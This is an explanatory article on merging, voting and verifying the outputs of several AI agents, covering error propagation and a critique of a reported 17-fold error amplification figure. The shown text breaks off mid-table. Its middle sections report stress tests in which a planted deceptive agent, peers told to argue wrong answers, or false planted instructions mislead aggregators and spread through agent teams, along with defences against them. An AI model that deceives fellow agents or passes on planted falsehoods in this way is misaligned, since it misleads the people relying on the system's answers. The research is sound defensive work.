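# Merging, voting and checking: how the outputs of several AI agents are combined, and when combining them adds errors

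## Combining several agents' answers: the basic ideas

An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, with or without tools such as web search, and returns an output. Developers often give several agents the same task because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and because some jobs are too large for one agent. The system must then combine the outputs into a single answer, document or program. It can write a new text from all of them, take a vote, have another model check them, or run a test. The choice of method strongly affects whether a mistake reaches the final output.

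Such systems are ordinary products in 2026. The research agent in Microsoft 365 can have Claude revise a report that GPT drafted, or show full reports from both models with a summary of where they agree and differ, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. The code editor Cursor can run one programming task on several models, each in a separate copy of the project, so that the user can pick the best result. OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* describes a service in which a panel of models answers a question, an analyst model compares the responses, and another model writes the final answer. This costs roughly four to five times as much as a single response.

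### Five lists of primes

Suppose five agents each list the primes below 100 and count them. Four list the correct 25. The fifth also lists 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13, so it reports 26.

The crudest merge keeps every number that appears on any list. The result has 26 "primes", including 91, so one agent's mistake ends up in the system's answer. A model that compares the five lists might leave out 91 because only one list contains it. But it might instead write that there are 25 or 26 primes depending on the count, which is worse than the answer four of the agents gave.

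With four answers of 25 and one of 26, a vote returns 25, and nobody has to examine 91. A checker, a sixth model that reads each list and accepts or rejects it, catches the error if it tries dividing 91 by 7, but passes the bad list if it makes the same mistake as the fifth agent. A test could be a few lines of code that try to divide every listed number by the smaller ones. That code rejects 91 every time, but it would pass a list that left out 97, because it checks only the numbers that are there.

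If four agents instead list 91 and only one does not, the vote returns the wrong answer, 26. The checker is as reliable as before, and the test still identifies the one correct list.

Each of the five lists is a **candidate**, which is one agent's output before any combining. An **aggregator** is the rule or model that turns several candidates into one final output. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes the question and the agents' complete records of work and returns one answer. In practice, many aggregators receive much less than that, often only the final answers without the searches and intermediate steps behind them.

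An aggregator either keeps one candidate unchanged and discards the rest (**selection**) or writes a new output that draws on several candidates (**synthesis**, or merging). *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) points out that a merged output can differ from every input. It can therefore be better than the best candidate, but it can also contain an error that none of the candidates had.

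**Adjudication** is any step that decides which contributions to discard, by vote, check or test. Selection always involves adjudication unless the choice is random, but synthesis only sometimes does. The crude merge of the five lists involved none, while the merge that dropped the out-of-place 91 did. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a team arrangement without adjudication, in which the aggregator joins the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. People call both procedures "merging", but a result about one may not hold for the other.

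Checkers and tests also need separate names because they fail in different ways. A **verifier** is a fallible judge of whether a candidate is correct, usually another model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by the probability that it accepts a correct candidate and the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The second probability, the **false acceptance rate**, is more important to check, because a verifier can accept every correct candidate simply by accepting everything.

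A verifier may also judge something slightly different from correctness. Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026) describes a small experiment in which five small models answered the same questions and a larger model checked whether the passages they cited supported their answers. A passage that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia supports the answer "Sydney", even though the capital is Canberra.

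An **oracle** is a source of verdicts outside the models, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a simulator. It can be incomplete, like the list without 97 that the code passed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) counts only a few domains with a sound oracle: code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant, and numerical answers with a key. It adds that a wrong answer can still pass a finite set of tests. There is usually no oracle for a market analysis or a summary of the medical literature.

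The idea of pooling fallible answers is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the jury theorem, which gives conditions under which a majority is right more often than a single juror. From the 1970s, engineers of critical systems had separate teams write the same program from one specification and used a voting step to compare the outputs. In the 1990s statisticians popularized ensembles, in which many predictors are trained on different samples of the data and their predictions are averaged or put to a vote. All of these methods need outputs that can be counted or averaged. Agents also return paragraphs, and *The Aggregation Problem*, an introductory essay, points out that nobody can take a majority vote on paragraphs. It then argues that synthesis is fundamentally more powerful than voting because it escapes Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, which says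 that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. This argument is weak because Arrow's theorem concerns preferences, and escaping it does nothing to make a merged text true.

### Competing and complementary candidates

The five lists of primes are **competing** candidates, meaning that they answer the same question and the system should keep only one. Suppose instead that the first agent searches the numbers from 1 to 20, the second searches 21 to 40, and so on up to 100. Their outputs are then **complementary** candidates, meaning that they cover different parts of one job, and the system joins all five to make the final list.

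Voting makes no sense here. The answer from the agent that searched 81 to 100 differs from the others because that agent searched different numbers, and discarding it would lose 83, 89 and 97. But if that agent wrongly lists 91 as prime, no other agent's answer will reveal the mistake, because none of them checked 91. Five agents working on five parts finish sooner than one agent would, but they give no more protection against mistakes.

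Both set-ups are called parallel agents, which is probably why people confuse them. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists both agents that handle different aspects of a task and agents that analyse the same content so that someone can aggregate their assessments. Anthropic's documentation for coding agents also lists a 500-file migration, which is complementary work, alongside research in which agents cross-check each other's findings.

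*Synthesis is not error correction*, a personal research note, recommends merging complementary outputs and voting on competing ones. This rule is a sensible starting point, but it is too simple for written reports. If eight agents each write a full report on the same open question, their reports compete, yet one may have the best evidence on costs and another on risks. Lee and colleagues compared an aggregator that wrote a new report with a version that had to adopt one candidate unchanged. The second did far worse on long research reports. The difference was smaller on factual questions with short answers, where a candidate tends to be plainly right or wrong, so there is less to gain from combining pieces.

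Some jobs also can't be usefully divided among agents. PlanCraft, one of the tests Kim and colleagues used, sets planning tasks in the game Minecraft. A single agent could craft a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, but only the third agent's work was necessary. On this test, every team arrangement scored 39 to 70 percent lower than the single agent.

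When a job has real parts, a system can combine the two set-ups. It can assign three agents to each stretch of twenty numbers, have them vote, and then join the five winning answers. This takes fifteen agents instead of five, but if only one agent in a stretch answers 91, the other two can now outvote it before the answers are joined.

### Average accuracy, coverage and final accuracy

Three numbers describe how a team does on a set of questions with known answers.

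- **Average accuracy** is the share of all candidates that are correct. It is also what a system can expect if it picks a candidate at random.
- **Coverage** is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct. Much of the literature calls it pass@k, where k is the number of candidates.
- **Final accuracy** is the share of questions for which the aggregator's output is correct. This is the only one of the three that a user ever sees.

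Suppose five agents answer ten questions. On three questions, four agents are right. On five, one agent is right and the other four all give the same wrong answer. On the last two, all five are wrong. The agents therefore give 12 + 5 = 17 correct answers out of 50, an average accuracy of 34%. Coverage is 80%, because at least one agent is right on eight of the ten questions. A majority vote gets three questions right, so final accuracy is 30%.

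The agents found the correct answer to eight questions, but the system returned it for only three. The vote did slightly worse than a random pick would have, because on five questions it discarded the one correct candidate. A perfect oracle choosing from the same fifty candidates would have returned all eight correct answers. Those five errors came from selection, so asking the agents to try harder on those questions would address the wrong problem. No selection method could have answered the last two questions correctly, because no agent produced a correct answer to either.

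Real systems show the same gap. Lee and colleagues had the model GLM-4.7-Flash make eight attempts at each of 155 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems.

| | Average accuracy | Coverage | Final accuracy with a vote | Selector quality of the vote |
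|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-question example | 34% | 80% | 30% | −0.09 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 8 attempts (Lee and colleagues) | 25% | 51% | 26% | 0.06 |
| Competition mathematics, 256 attempts (Bay and Yearick) | 27% | 88% | 45% | 0.30 |

The last column uses a measure from Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*. **Selector quality** is the distance an aggregator covers between the average candidate and the best one. For answers that are simply right or wrong it comes to

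selector quality = (final accuracy − average accuracy) / (coverage − average accuracy).

On the exam questions, voting was barely more accurate than a single attempt. Merging the eight final answers with one call to the same model raised accuracy to 33%, and the best aggregator, an agent that could search through the eight records of work, reached 37%. On a scale where a random pick scores 0 and a perfect selector scores 1, those results are about 0.30 and 0.48, so even the best method achieved less than half of the possible improvement over a random pick.

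More attempts alone do not close the gap. In the mathematics data, voting accuracy had levelled off by about 64 attempts, while coverage kept rising. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already reported this pattern. Coverage came close to perfect, but voting and selection by a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) both levelled off before 100 samples. Extra candidates make it more likely that at least one is correct, but they do not help identify it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that this requires an additional signal, such as one from running the code, a proof checker, or a reviewer with relevant information.

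Coverage itself is easy to overestimate. If each of N candidates for a question is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then coverage on that question is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With the exam's average of p = 0.25 and N = 8, the formula gives 90%, but the measured figure was 51%. The formula holds for one question at a time, and questions differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, a model that always solves a quarter of the questions and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 25% and a coverage of 25%, however many attempts it makes. Bay and Yearick prove that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, and that real coverage falls below this bound whenever some questions are harder than others.

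Coverage limits the accuracy of selection but not of synthesis, because a merging model can combine a correct date from one failed attempt with a correct name from another to produce an answer that no agent gave. Lee and colleagues found that final accuracy rose above coverage on one set of web-research questions when a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, merged the attempts of GLM-4.7-Flash. Some of that gain may come from the stronger model's own ability rather than from the merging. A merging model can also choose the wrong date and the wrong name when it writes a new answer.

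## How a merged answer keeps and spreads errors

*Synthesis is not error correction* argues that merging offers no protection against mistakes. The aggregator tries to keep what each agent contributed, and it can do that without comparing the contributions to see which are true. One agent's mistake therefore survives into the merged text unless the aggregator happens to notice it.

Joining outputs end to end keeps everything, but in many prompts developers instruct the aggregator to discard some of the material. *Learning What to Retain* (2026), a paper on routing work among agents, instructs its aggregator to weigh the other agents' analyses, identify errors and commit to the most reliable answer. Lee and colleagues have their aggregator check that each agent's claims match what its tools returned. If no attempt is fully reliable, the aggregator may use only verified parts.

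A capable model sometimes merges answers well. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes three agents that looked for a character's reply in a video clip. One couldn't get the transcript, one found the quotation through a web search, and one recalled it from memory. The merging model set aside the failed attempt and returned the quotation. It also treated the recollection as confirmation of the search result. That support is weaker than it looks, because a model may have learned the line from similar web pages.

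So the argument depends on how often the aggregator detects errors, and telling it to find them doesn't ensure that it will. Some aggregators, particularly specially trained ones, do correct more errors than they introduce.

An error **propagates** when it passes from one agent's output into the final output, either as a statement or as an assumption behind a conclusion. **Correction** occurs when a contribution contains an error and the final output does not. **Error amplification** is the error rate of the combined system divided by the error rate of a single agent, so a value above 1 means the team is less reliable than one agent. Errors can propagate without amplification. For example, a system that returns the output of a randomly chosen agent passes on every error in that output, but its amplification is 1.

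### Error growth with the number of parts

Suppose a report has n parts and a different agent writes each one. Each part is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong part spoils the report. All n parts are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the report fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With five parts and a 10% error rate, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, about four times the error rate of one agent.

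Banu (2026) proves in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* that amplification in this model can't exceed n, the number of agents. The chance that at least one agent makes an error is at most the sum of their separate chances, np. Dividing that by the single agent's error rate, p, gives n. Kim and colleagues reported a figure of 17.2 for three agents, which is far above the limit of 3, so it must measure something else.

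Banu then adds a central checker that catches each error with probability d. An error now reaches the report only if it occurs and escapes, which has probability p(1 − d). The report fails with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n, and the upper bound on amplification falls to n(1 − d). For five parts the formulas give:

| Error rate of one agent | Failure, no checker | Amplification | Failure, checker catches half | Amplification |
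|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.9 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 41% | 4.1 | 23% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 83% | 2.8 | 56% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 97% | 1.9 | 76% | 1.5 |

Amplification comes close to five only when errors are rare. A low amplification factor may just mean that the agents were already unreliable, because a system can't fail more than 100% of the time. At a 10% error rate, the checker would have to catch about 79% of errors to bring the report back to a 10% failure rate, assuming it never damages a correct part.

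Banu assumes independent errors, but the bound of n holds without that assumption. If all five agents always erred together, the report would fail 10% of the time and amplification would be 1. Shared errors therefore make the report fail less often than separate ones do, the opposite of what happens in a vote.

When the parts are complementary, a single agent that wrote all five at the same error rate would also fail 41% of the time, so the fourfold increase is not a reason to avoid teams. The increase comes from comparing a whole report with one of its five parts.

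The formula is an argument against merging when the candidates are alternative answers to the same question. Suppose five agents each answer the whole question, each answer has a 10% chance of including a false claim, and the merge keeps every claim. The merged answer is free of false claims only 59% of the time, compared with 90% for any single answer.

This applies to false additions, not omissions. The crude merge that put 91 in the list of primes would also include 97 if only one of the five agents had listed it. Keeping everything is therefore reasonable when missing something is the main danger and somebody will check the result, as in a first search for bugs.

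### Lost sources and misplaced evidence

An aggregator can't check a claim if the evidence for it was lost before reaching the aggregator. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, using three open-source deep-research systems in which agents search the web and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles a report with citations. They compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, so an agent wasn't blamed for faithfully repeating a falsehood from its input. Mistakes included unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations.

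In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the extracts copied from single web pages had a mistake. The figure was 62% for sentences in summaries that combined all the pages from a search, and 71% for the research notes written from them. The test was easier for the copied extracts, since their only possible fault was missing context. But another system, MS-Agent, summarized one document at a time in its own words, and only 0.9% of the sentences in those summaries had a mistake. Many of the mistakes seem to start when a system combines documents, although the two systems also used different models.

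In the final reports, the cited sources supported only 59% of the sentences that needed a citation for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation faults. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the numbers of internal notes instead of source documents, so readers had no source to look up.

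Other errors began earlier. In one case, a search agent made up a claim, and the research agent and the orchestrator both passed it on accurately. Nothing in their input indicated that the claim was false.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple fixes on AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the research notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Neither fix changed the reports' overall quality score. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

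An answer can also keep a piece of evidence but attach it to the wrong item. Suppose an agent compares two jackets for a customer who wants a waterproof one. It recommends the first jacket and describes it as waterproof, but that description appeared only on the second jacket's page. A check that only looks for the word "waterproof" somewhere in the evidence would pass the statement.

Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, give this failure its name. A claim about the chosen item counts as a phantom merge if the evidence for that item doesn't support it and at least one of these conditions holds:

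- The claim is true of another item that the agent looked at.
- The claim restates something the user asked for as if it were a fact about the item.
- Neither of these applies, and the claim contradicts what the agent saw about the item.

They tested four models in four settings: online shopping and customer service for airlines, telecoms and retail. Phantom merges occurred in all 16 combinations of model and setting, at rates from 0.4% to 54% of runs. In shopping, the most common kind was reporting the user's own requirement as a feature of the product. In a shopping sample deliberately selected to include many phantom merges, 30% to 56% of the runs that chose a correct product still made at least one such claim about it.

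This failure occurred in single agents, but an aggregator that reads several agents' notes on several products must also keep each fact with its item. In a separate shopping test, a correction step that rewrote or deleted suspect claims using only evidence about the chosen item cut the share of affected runs from 51% to 6%. The corrected answers had about 81% as many claims as the originals. Zhu and colleagues measured the result largely with their own detection method, plus manual spot checks, so the true share after correction may be somewhat higher than 6%.

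### Repetition, length and confidence

Three agents that report the same thing may all have read the same web page. If a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and a report is right 65% of the time, three independent reports that agree justify 86% confidence, while three copies of one report justify 65%, the same as a single report.

Many real cases fall in between, because agents can read the same source and make separate mistakes in reporting it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works out the correct answer for such cases. In its test, a model received six reports, three from each of two sources, and had to give a probability. If the errors are fully independent, three agreeing reports from one source should count as three. As the errors become more closely linked, the three reports should count as 1.7, then 1.3, and finally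 one.

A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, this made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate. Both followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved away from the correct probabilities by almost exactly the rule's own error, so their original answers must have been nearly perfect. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. The prompts stated how closely the reports were linked, which an aggregator in ordinary use would rarely know.

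*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount a message repeated exactly, and that a model adopts a wrong answer more readily when it already considered that answer plausible. This matters for merging because an aggregator built on the same model as the agents will probably find the same mistakes plausible. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) cites work in which models preferred institutional sources until a less credible source was repeated often enough to reverse the preference. It contrasts this with the newsroom two-source rule, under which journalists count independent sources, not the outlets that carried the story.

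An aggregator is affected by more than the number of agents that agree. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one representative agent read the answers and reasons of five peers and then gave a final answer. Between zero and five of the peers had instructions to argue for the same wrong option. The table gives the representative's accuracy in three of the tests. The two sets of ambiguous questions test for social stereotypes, and the correct answer to each question is that the text doesn't give enough information.

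| Wrong peers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ambiguous questions about gender | 97% | 98% | 96% | 83% | 38% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, science and mathematics | 54% | 51% | 48% | 41% | 29% | 20% |
| o4-mini, ambiguous questions about race | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |

Ko and colleagues emphasize that accuracy collapses once wrong peers form a majority, even for the reasoning model o4-mini, but a majority vote would have done worse. If three of five peers choose the same wrong option, a vote returns it every time, whereas GPT-4o still answered 83% of the gender questions correctly.

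The results on length and style count more heavily against merging, because a vote ignores both. When Ko and colleagues lengthened a single wrong peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell by about ten percentage points on questions whose text contained the answer. In one example, several peers each gave the correct answer in one sentence, but the representative adopted the wrong answer, and its exact wording, from a peer that wrote five sentences. When three wrong peers claimed expertise or presented formal-looking logic, Qwen2.5 14B lost further accuracy on academic questions, but the smaller Qwen2.5 7B did not.

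Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a good current system. The representative was told to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so it relied on them partly because it was following instructions. The models are also old, and the experiment doesn't show how a late-2026 model would behave if it were told to check the reasons against the question.

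### One misleading agent among seven

One bad member can harm a team even when most of its members are honest. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested this in a Mixture-of-Agents system. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write new ones, and an aggregator reads the new answers and writes the final one.

The main test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator was given the question but not the passage. The other six agents had the passage, and the honest ones were also given the correct answer and had to argue for it without naming it. With Mixtral 8x22B as the aggregator, accuracy was 38% without help and 93% with six honest agents. When one agent in the second layer argued against the correct answer, accuracy fell to 44%.

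In that case, the most severe in the study, each agent had only a piece of the passage, and the misleading agent could invent evidence. When every agent had the whole passage and the aggregator was Llama 3.1 70B, one misleading agent lowered accuracy from 97% to 88%. Wolf and colleagues also tested an agent that received a wrong answer presented as correct, with no instruction to deceive. This is closer to an ordinary mistake, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

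Ordinary mistakes lowered accuracy substantially when the agents held different pieces of the passage, probably because no other agent had seen the relevant material, as with the primes split by range. Removing the mistaken agent from the second layer, together with its piece, raised accuracy by 15 percentage points with Llama as the aggregator and by 26 with Mixtral.

On open-ended questions, a judge model rated the honest team's answers above those of a GPT-4 reference model 49% of the time. With one deceptive agent on the team, this fell to 38%, about what the aggregator scored by itself. A larger aggregator didn't reduce this drop, although it helped on the multiple-choice test.

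Wolf and colleagues then tried several defences. The best one on the multiple-choice test sorted the second-layer answers into two groups by similarity of meaning and discarded the smaller group before the aggregator saw it. This raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. Accuracy reached only 55% when the aggregator instead received all the answers, each labelled with its group. Discarding the smaller group is close to taking a vote on paragraphs, and like a vote it loses a correct answer that only a minority gave.

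### Errors that later agents build on

When agents work in sequence or over several rounds, later work can build on an earlier false statement. For example, a planner names the wrong data source, a programmer writes code for it, and a reviewer finds that the code matches the plan. The error then appears in several documents that agree with one another.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one error in agent teams built with six popular frameworks and tracked which agents adopted it. The teams had three or four agents, usually including a reviewer. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, placed in the first agent's standing instructions. An agent counted as adopting the error if its output stated or relied on it without explicitly rejecting it.

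| Structure | Framework | Agents that had adopted the error by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent passes work to the next | MetaGPT | 100% |
| Chain | LangChain | 89% |
| Star: a coordinator exchanges messages with each worker | LangGraph | 100% |
| Star | CrewAI | 100% |
| Mesh: all agents read a shared conversation | AutoGen | 100% |
| Mesh | CAMEL | 100% |

In the two star-shaped systems, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. The coordinators largely stopped workers' errors from spreading, which is some evidence for the objection that a central agent does notice mistakes. But a mistake by the coordinator itself is the worst kind, because no other agent can stop it before it reaches the rest of the team.

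The figures near 100% need careful interpretation because they come from errors placed in the agents' standing instructions. Agents have good reason to trust those instructions, so an error there is more like a bad briefing than a colleague's mistake. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 47% of runs.

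Their model of how an error spreads resembles the formula for merging. If an agent reads k messages that contain the error, and each leads it to adopt the error with probability β, the agent adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)^k. They estimated β by tracking a meaningless codeword through teams of five, and found it was 0.37 in a fully connected team. If four agents in such a team all repeat the codeword, the fifth would therefore repeat it in the next round with a probability of 84%. These figures measure copying, and it is easier to get an agent to copy a word than to convince it of something false.

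In the model, the warning sign for early growth is that β times the spectral radius of the network exceeds the rate at which agents drop the error. The spectral radius reflects how strongly messages circulate in loops. It is zero in a one-way chain, so the test predicts that errors there will die out. In the paper's own calibration, however, the codeword reached about 92% of the agents in such a chain. The test may be useful for teams that talk back and forth, but it misses the simple case of an error passed down a line.

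Xie and colleagues also claim that late correction is harder, but they measured only how many rounds of contaminated work had accumulated before someone intervened. That number grows with time almost by definition. It shows how much work there is to redo, which matters, but it doesn't show that agents resist the correction.

A filter between the agents can limit the spread. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims that the system has already confirmed. If the record contradicts a claim, the filter returns it to the agent that wrote it, along with the conflicting evidence. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the filter either passes it on with a warning label or checks it against a prepared knowledge base. In tests with planted false claims, some of them written to look like official notices, the version that used the fewest tokens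 (the word fragments that models process) kept the false claims out of the final output in 89% of runs, and the strictest version did so in 94%. Asking agents to review their own work before sending it did so in 32%. The strictest version used about 58,000 tokens for each usable result, compared with 13,000 for self-review. These results are probably too optimistic for open-ended research, where a team would seldom have a prepared knowledge base to check against.

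Detecting false claims barely helped when the system did not also remove them. Xie and colleagues kept the checks but switched off the step that blocks false claims and sends them back. Only 3% of runs then ended clean, compared with 2% with no filter, even though the checks used nearly five times as many tokens.

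## What the reported 17-fold error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues' figure of 17.2 is probably the most quoted number about teams of agents. It comes from agents working without a check, which failed to finish tasks about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and failed less often than a single agent on a set of finance questions. The figure is easy to misread as meaning that such agents make 17 times as many mistakes as one agent.

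### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues, a group at Google and MIT, published the study in December 2025 and later extended it. The later version covers 260 configurations, each of which is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the main set ran from GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so all of them are now old. The benchmarks cover financial analysis, web research, office tasks, crafting in Minecraft, software repair and command-line work. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

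- **Independent:** three agents work without any contact, and an aggregator joins their outputs end to end. It doesn't compare them or take a vote.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and checks their work.
- **Hybrid:** a centralized team whose workers can also send each other some messages.

Kim and colleagues matched the token budgets, at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so that teams couldn't win just by computing more. Three independent agents therefore had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The match may not have been exact. Hybrid teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents but only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used almost five times as many tokens. By the same calculation, independent teams used about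 1.3 times as many tokens as single agents. Either way, each independent agent had less than half the single agent's tokens, whereas a developer who runs three agents in parallel would normally give each one a full budget.

Results depended heavily on the task. Centralized teams raised success on the finance questions from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In Minecraft, independent teams lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average change on the first four benchmarks was −3.5%, but the 95% interval runs from −18.6% to +25.7%, which is too wide to show whether teams help or hurt on average. *Synthesis is not error correction* nonetheless repeats the average as a finding that teams hurt performance.

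### Amplification compared with failure rates

The next table lists each arrangement's reported amplification and its average success rate on the first four benchmarks. The last column is the arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's. For independent teams, this ratio is (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534, or 1.18.

| Arrangement | Reported amplification | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent |
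|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

A ratio of failure rates couldn't have reached 17.2 here. The single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. A ratio of 17.2 would require the single agents to fail less than 6% of the time.

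The December version nevertheless defined amplification as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, and called it a relative failure probability. The later version calls it a trace-level quantity, meaning it describes what the agents wrote while working, not their final results. Kim and colleagues estimated amplification by analysing tokens, and put the ratio of task error rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The two measures can differ widely. If an agent misreads a revenue figure and repeats it in ten later steps, the trace contains many wrong statements, but the task fails only once.

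The token analysis labels material in the agents' reasoning as unique to one agent, shared or contradictory. It counts two assertions as contradictory when they score as very dissimilar on an automatic measure. This is a poor test of contradiction, because "revenue rose" and "revenue fell" are nearly identical as text, while two true statements about different things can be very dissimilar.

The range of 1.1 to 1.3 isn't fully consistent with the success rates either. It fits the independent teams, but the success rates give about 1 for the other three. The difference may come from averaging over different benchmarks or in a different way.

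The December version also gives separate figures for factual errors. Arrangements with an orchestrator or a debate reduced these errors by 22.7% on average, a ratio of 0.77, and the independent arrangement increased them by 4.6%, a ratio of 1.05. Under the December definition, these ratios should match the reported amplification factors, but those are 4.4 to 7.8 for the first group and 17.2 for the independent arrangement. So the study reports both that centralized teams multiply errors by more than four and that they make fewer errors than a single agent.

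In a breakdown by type of error, the rates for independent teams lie within the ranges for single agents, nowhere near a 17-fold increase. The teams contradicted themselves at a rate of 16.8%, made accumulated numerical errors at 23.2% and left out necessary context at 24.1%.

The independent arrangement's results varied a great deal between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Success, one agent | Success, independent team | Ratio of failure rates |
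|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 35% | 55% | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | 35% | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 1.2 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 1.2 |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 1.9 |

On the finance questions, joining three outputs without any check cut failures by about 30%. Those answers are graded partly against experts' lists of expected points, so a joined answer may score well by including more of those points, even if it also includes more mistakes. In Minecraft, each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on, so three sequences of moves joined into one seem unlikely to make a good plan.

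### Amplification as a predictor of success

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts success from the model's general capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Error amplification should be a strong predictor if it drove the results, but in the December version it had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.44). They concluded that efficiency and overhead explained the differences better, though the heading for this result still included the phrase "catastrophic failure modes".

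Amplification might matter more where single agents already do well, since there are more correct answers to spoil. The interaction between amplification and the single agent's score was not significant in the December version (p = 0.11). It is significant in the later version (p = 0.03), even after adjusting for the similarity of results on the same benchmark, but it is not among the three predictors that survive a correction for testing 19 hypotheses.

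The regression is badly suited to testing whether errors matter, so none of this shows that they don't. Amplification is a constant for each arrangement, so every independent team has the value 17.2 whatever its model or task. Five arrangements can separate the effects of at most four such constants, and the December regression has six, including the number of agents. One of the six, efficiency, is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns, so it already contains the outcome it is supposed to predict.

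The later version is more cautious. It adds two benchmarks, with only 20 tasks each. The regression now explains 37% of the variation in held-out data, or 41% with a different measure of capability, down from 52%. The summary omits the 17.2 figure and states only that arrangements without central verification tend to propagate errors more. The conclusion still includes the figure, now labeled "trace-level".

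### The 45% threshold

The study's other well-known result is that adding agents brings diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In the December regression, the effect of adding agents is 0.052 − 0.404 × (the single agent's score), with all quantities in standardized units. The effect reaches zero when the single agent's score is 0.052 / 0.404 = 0.129, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

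The figure is imprecise. A standardized value of 0.129 is slightly above average, and the average single-agent score was 46.6%, so the threshold should be slightly above 46.6%. More importantly, the 0.052 estimate has a 95% interval from −0.061 to 0.166, which includes zero, so the data barely constrain the threshold.

The later version calls the finding confirmed, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.018. Those p-values are for the single agent's score as a predictor by itself. Its coefficient is positive in the December version, which means that success is higher where single agents already do well. That isn't evidence of diminishing returns. Diminishing returns would appear in the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which isn't significant after either correction.

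It is still plausible that teams help less when a single agent already does well. On the software repair tasks, GPT-5 nano solved 1 of 20 by itself and 7 of 20 in a centralized team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 14 to 10. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds more than about 55% of the time cannot make a relative gain of 80.8%. One exception is the office tasks, where single agents solved 62.9% and decentralized teams solved 66.4%.

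Kim and colleagues then tested three newer models on web research.

| Model | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
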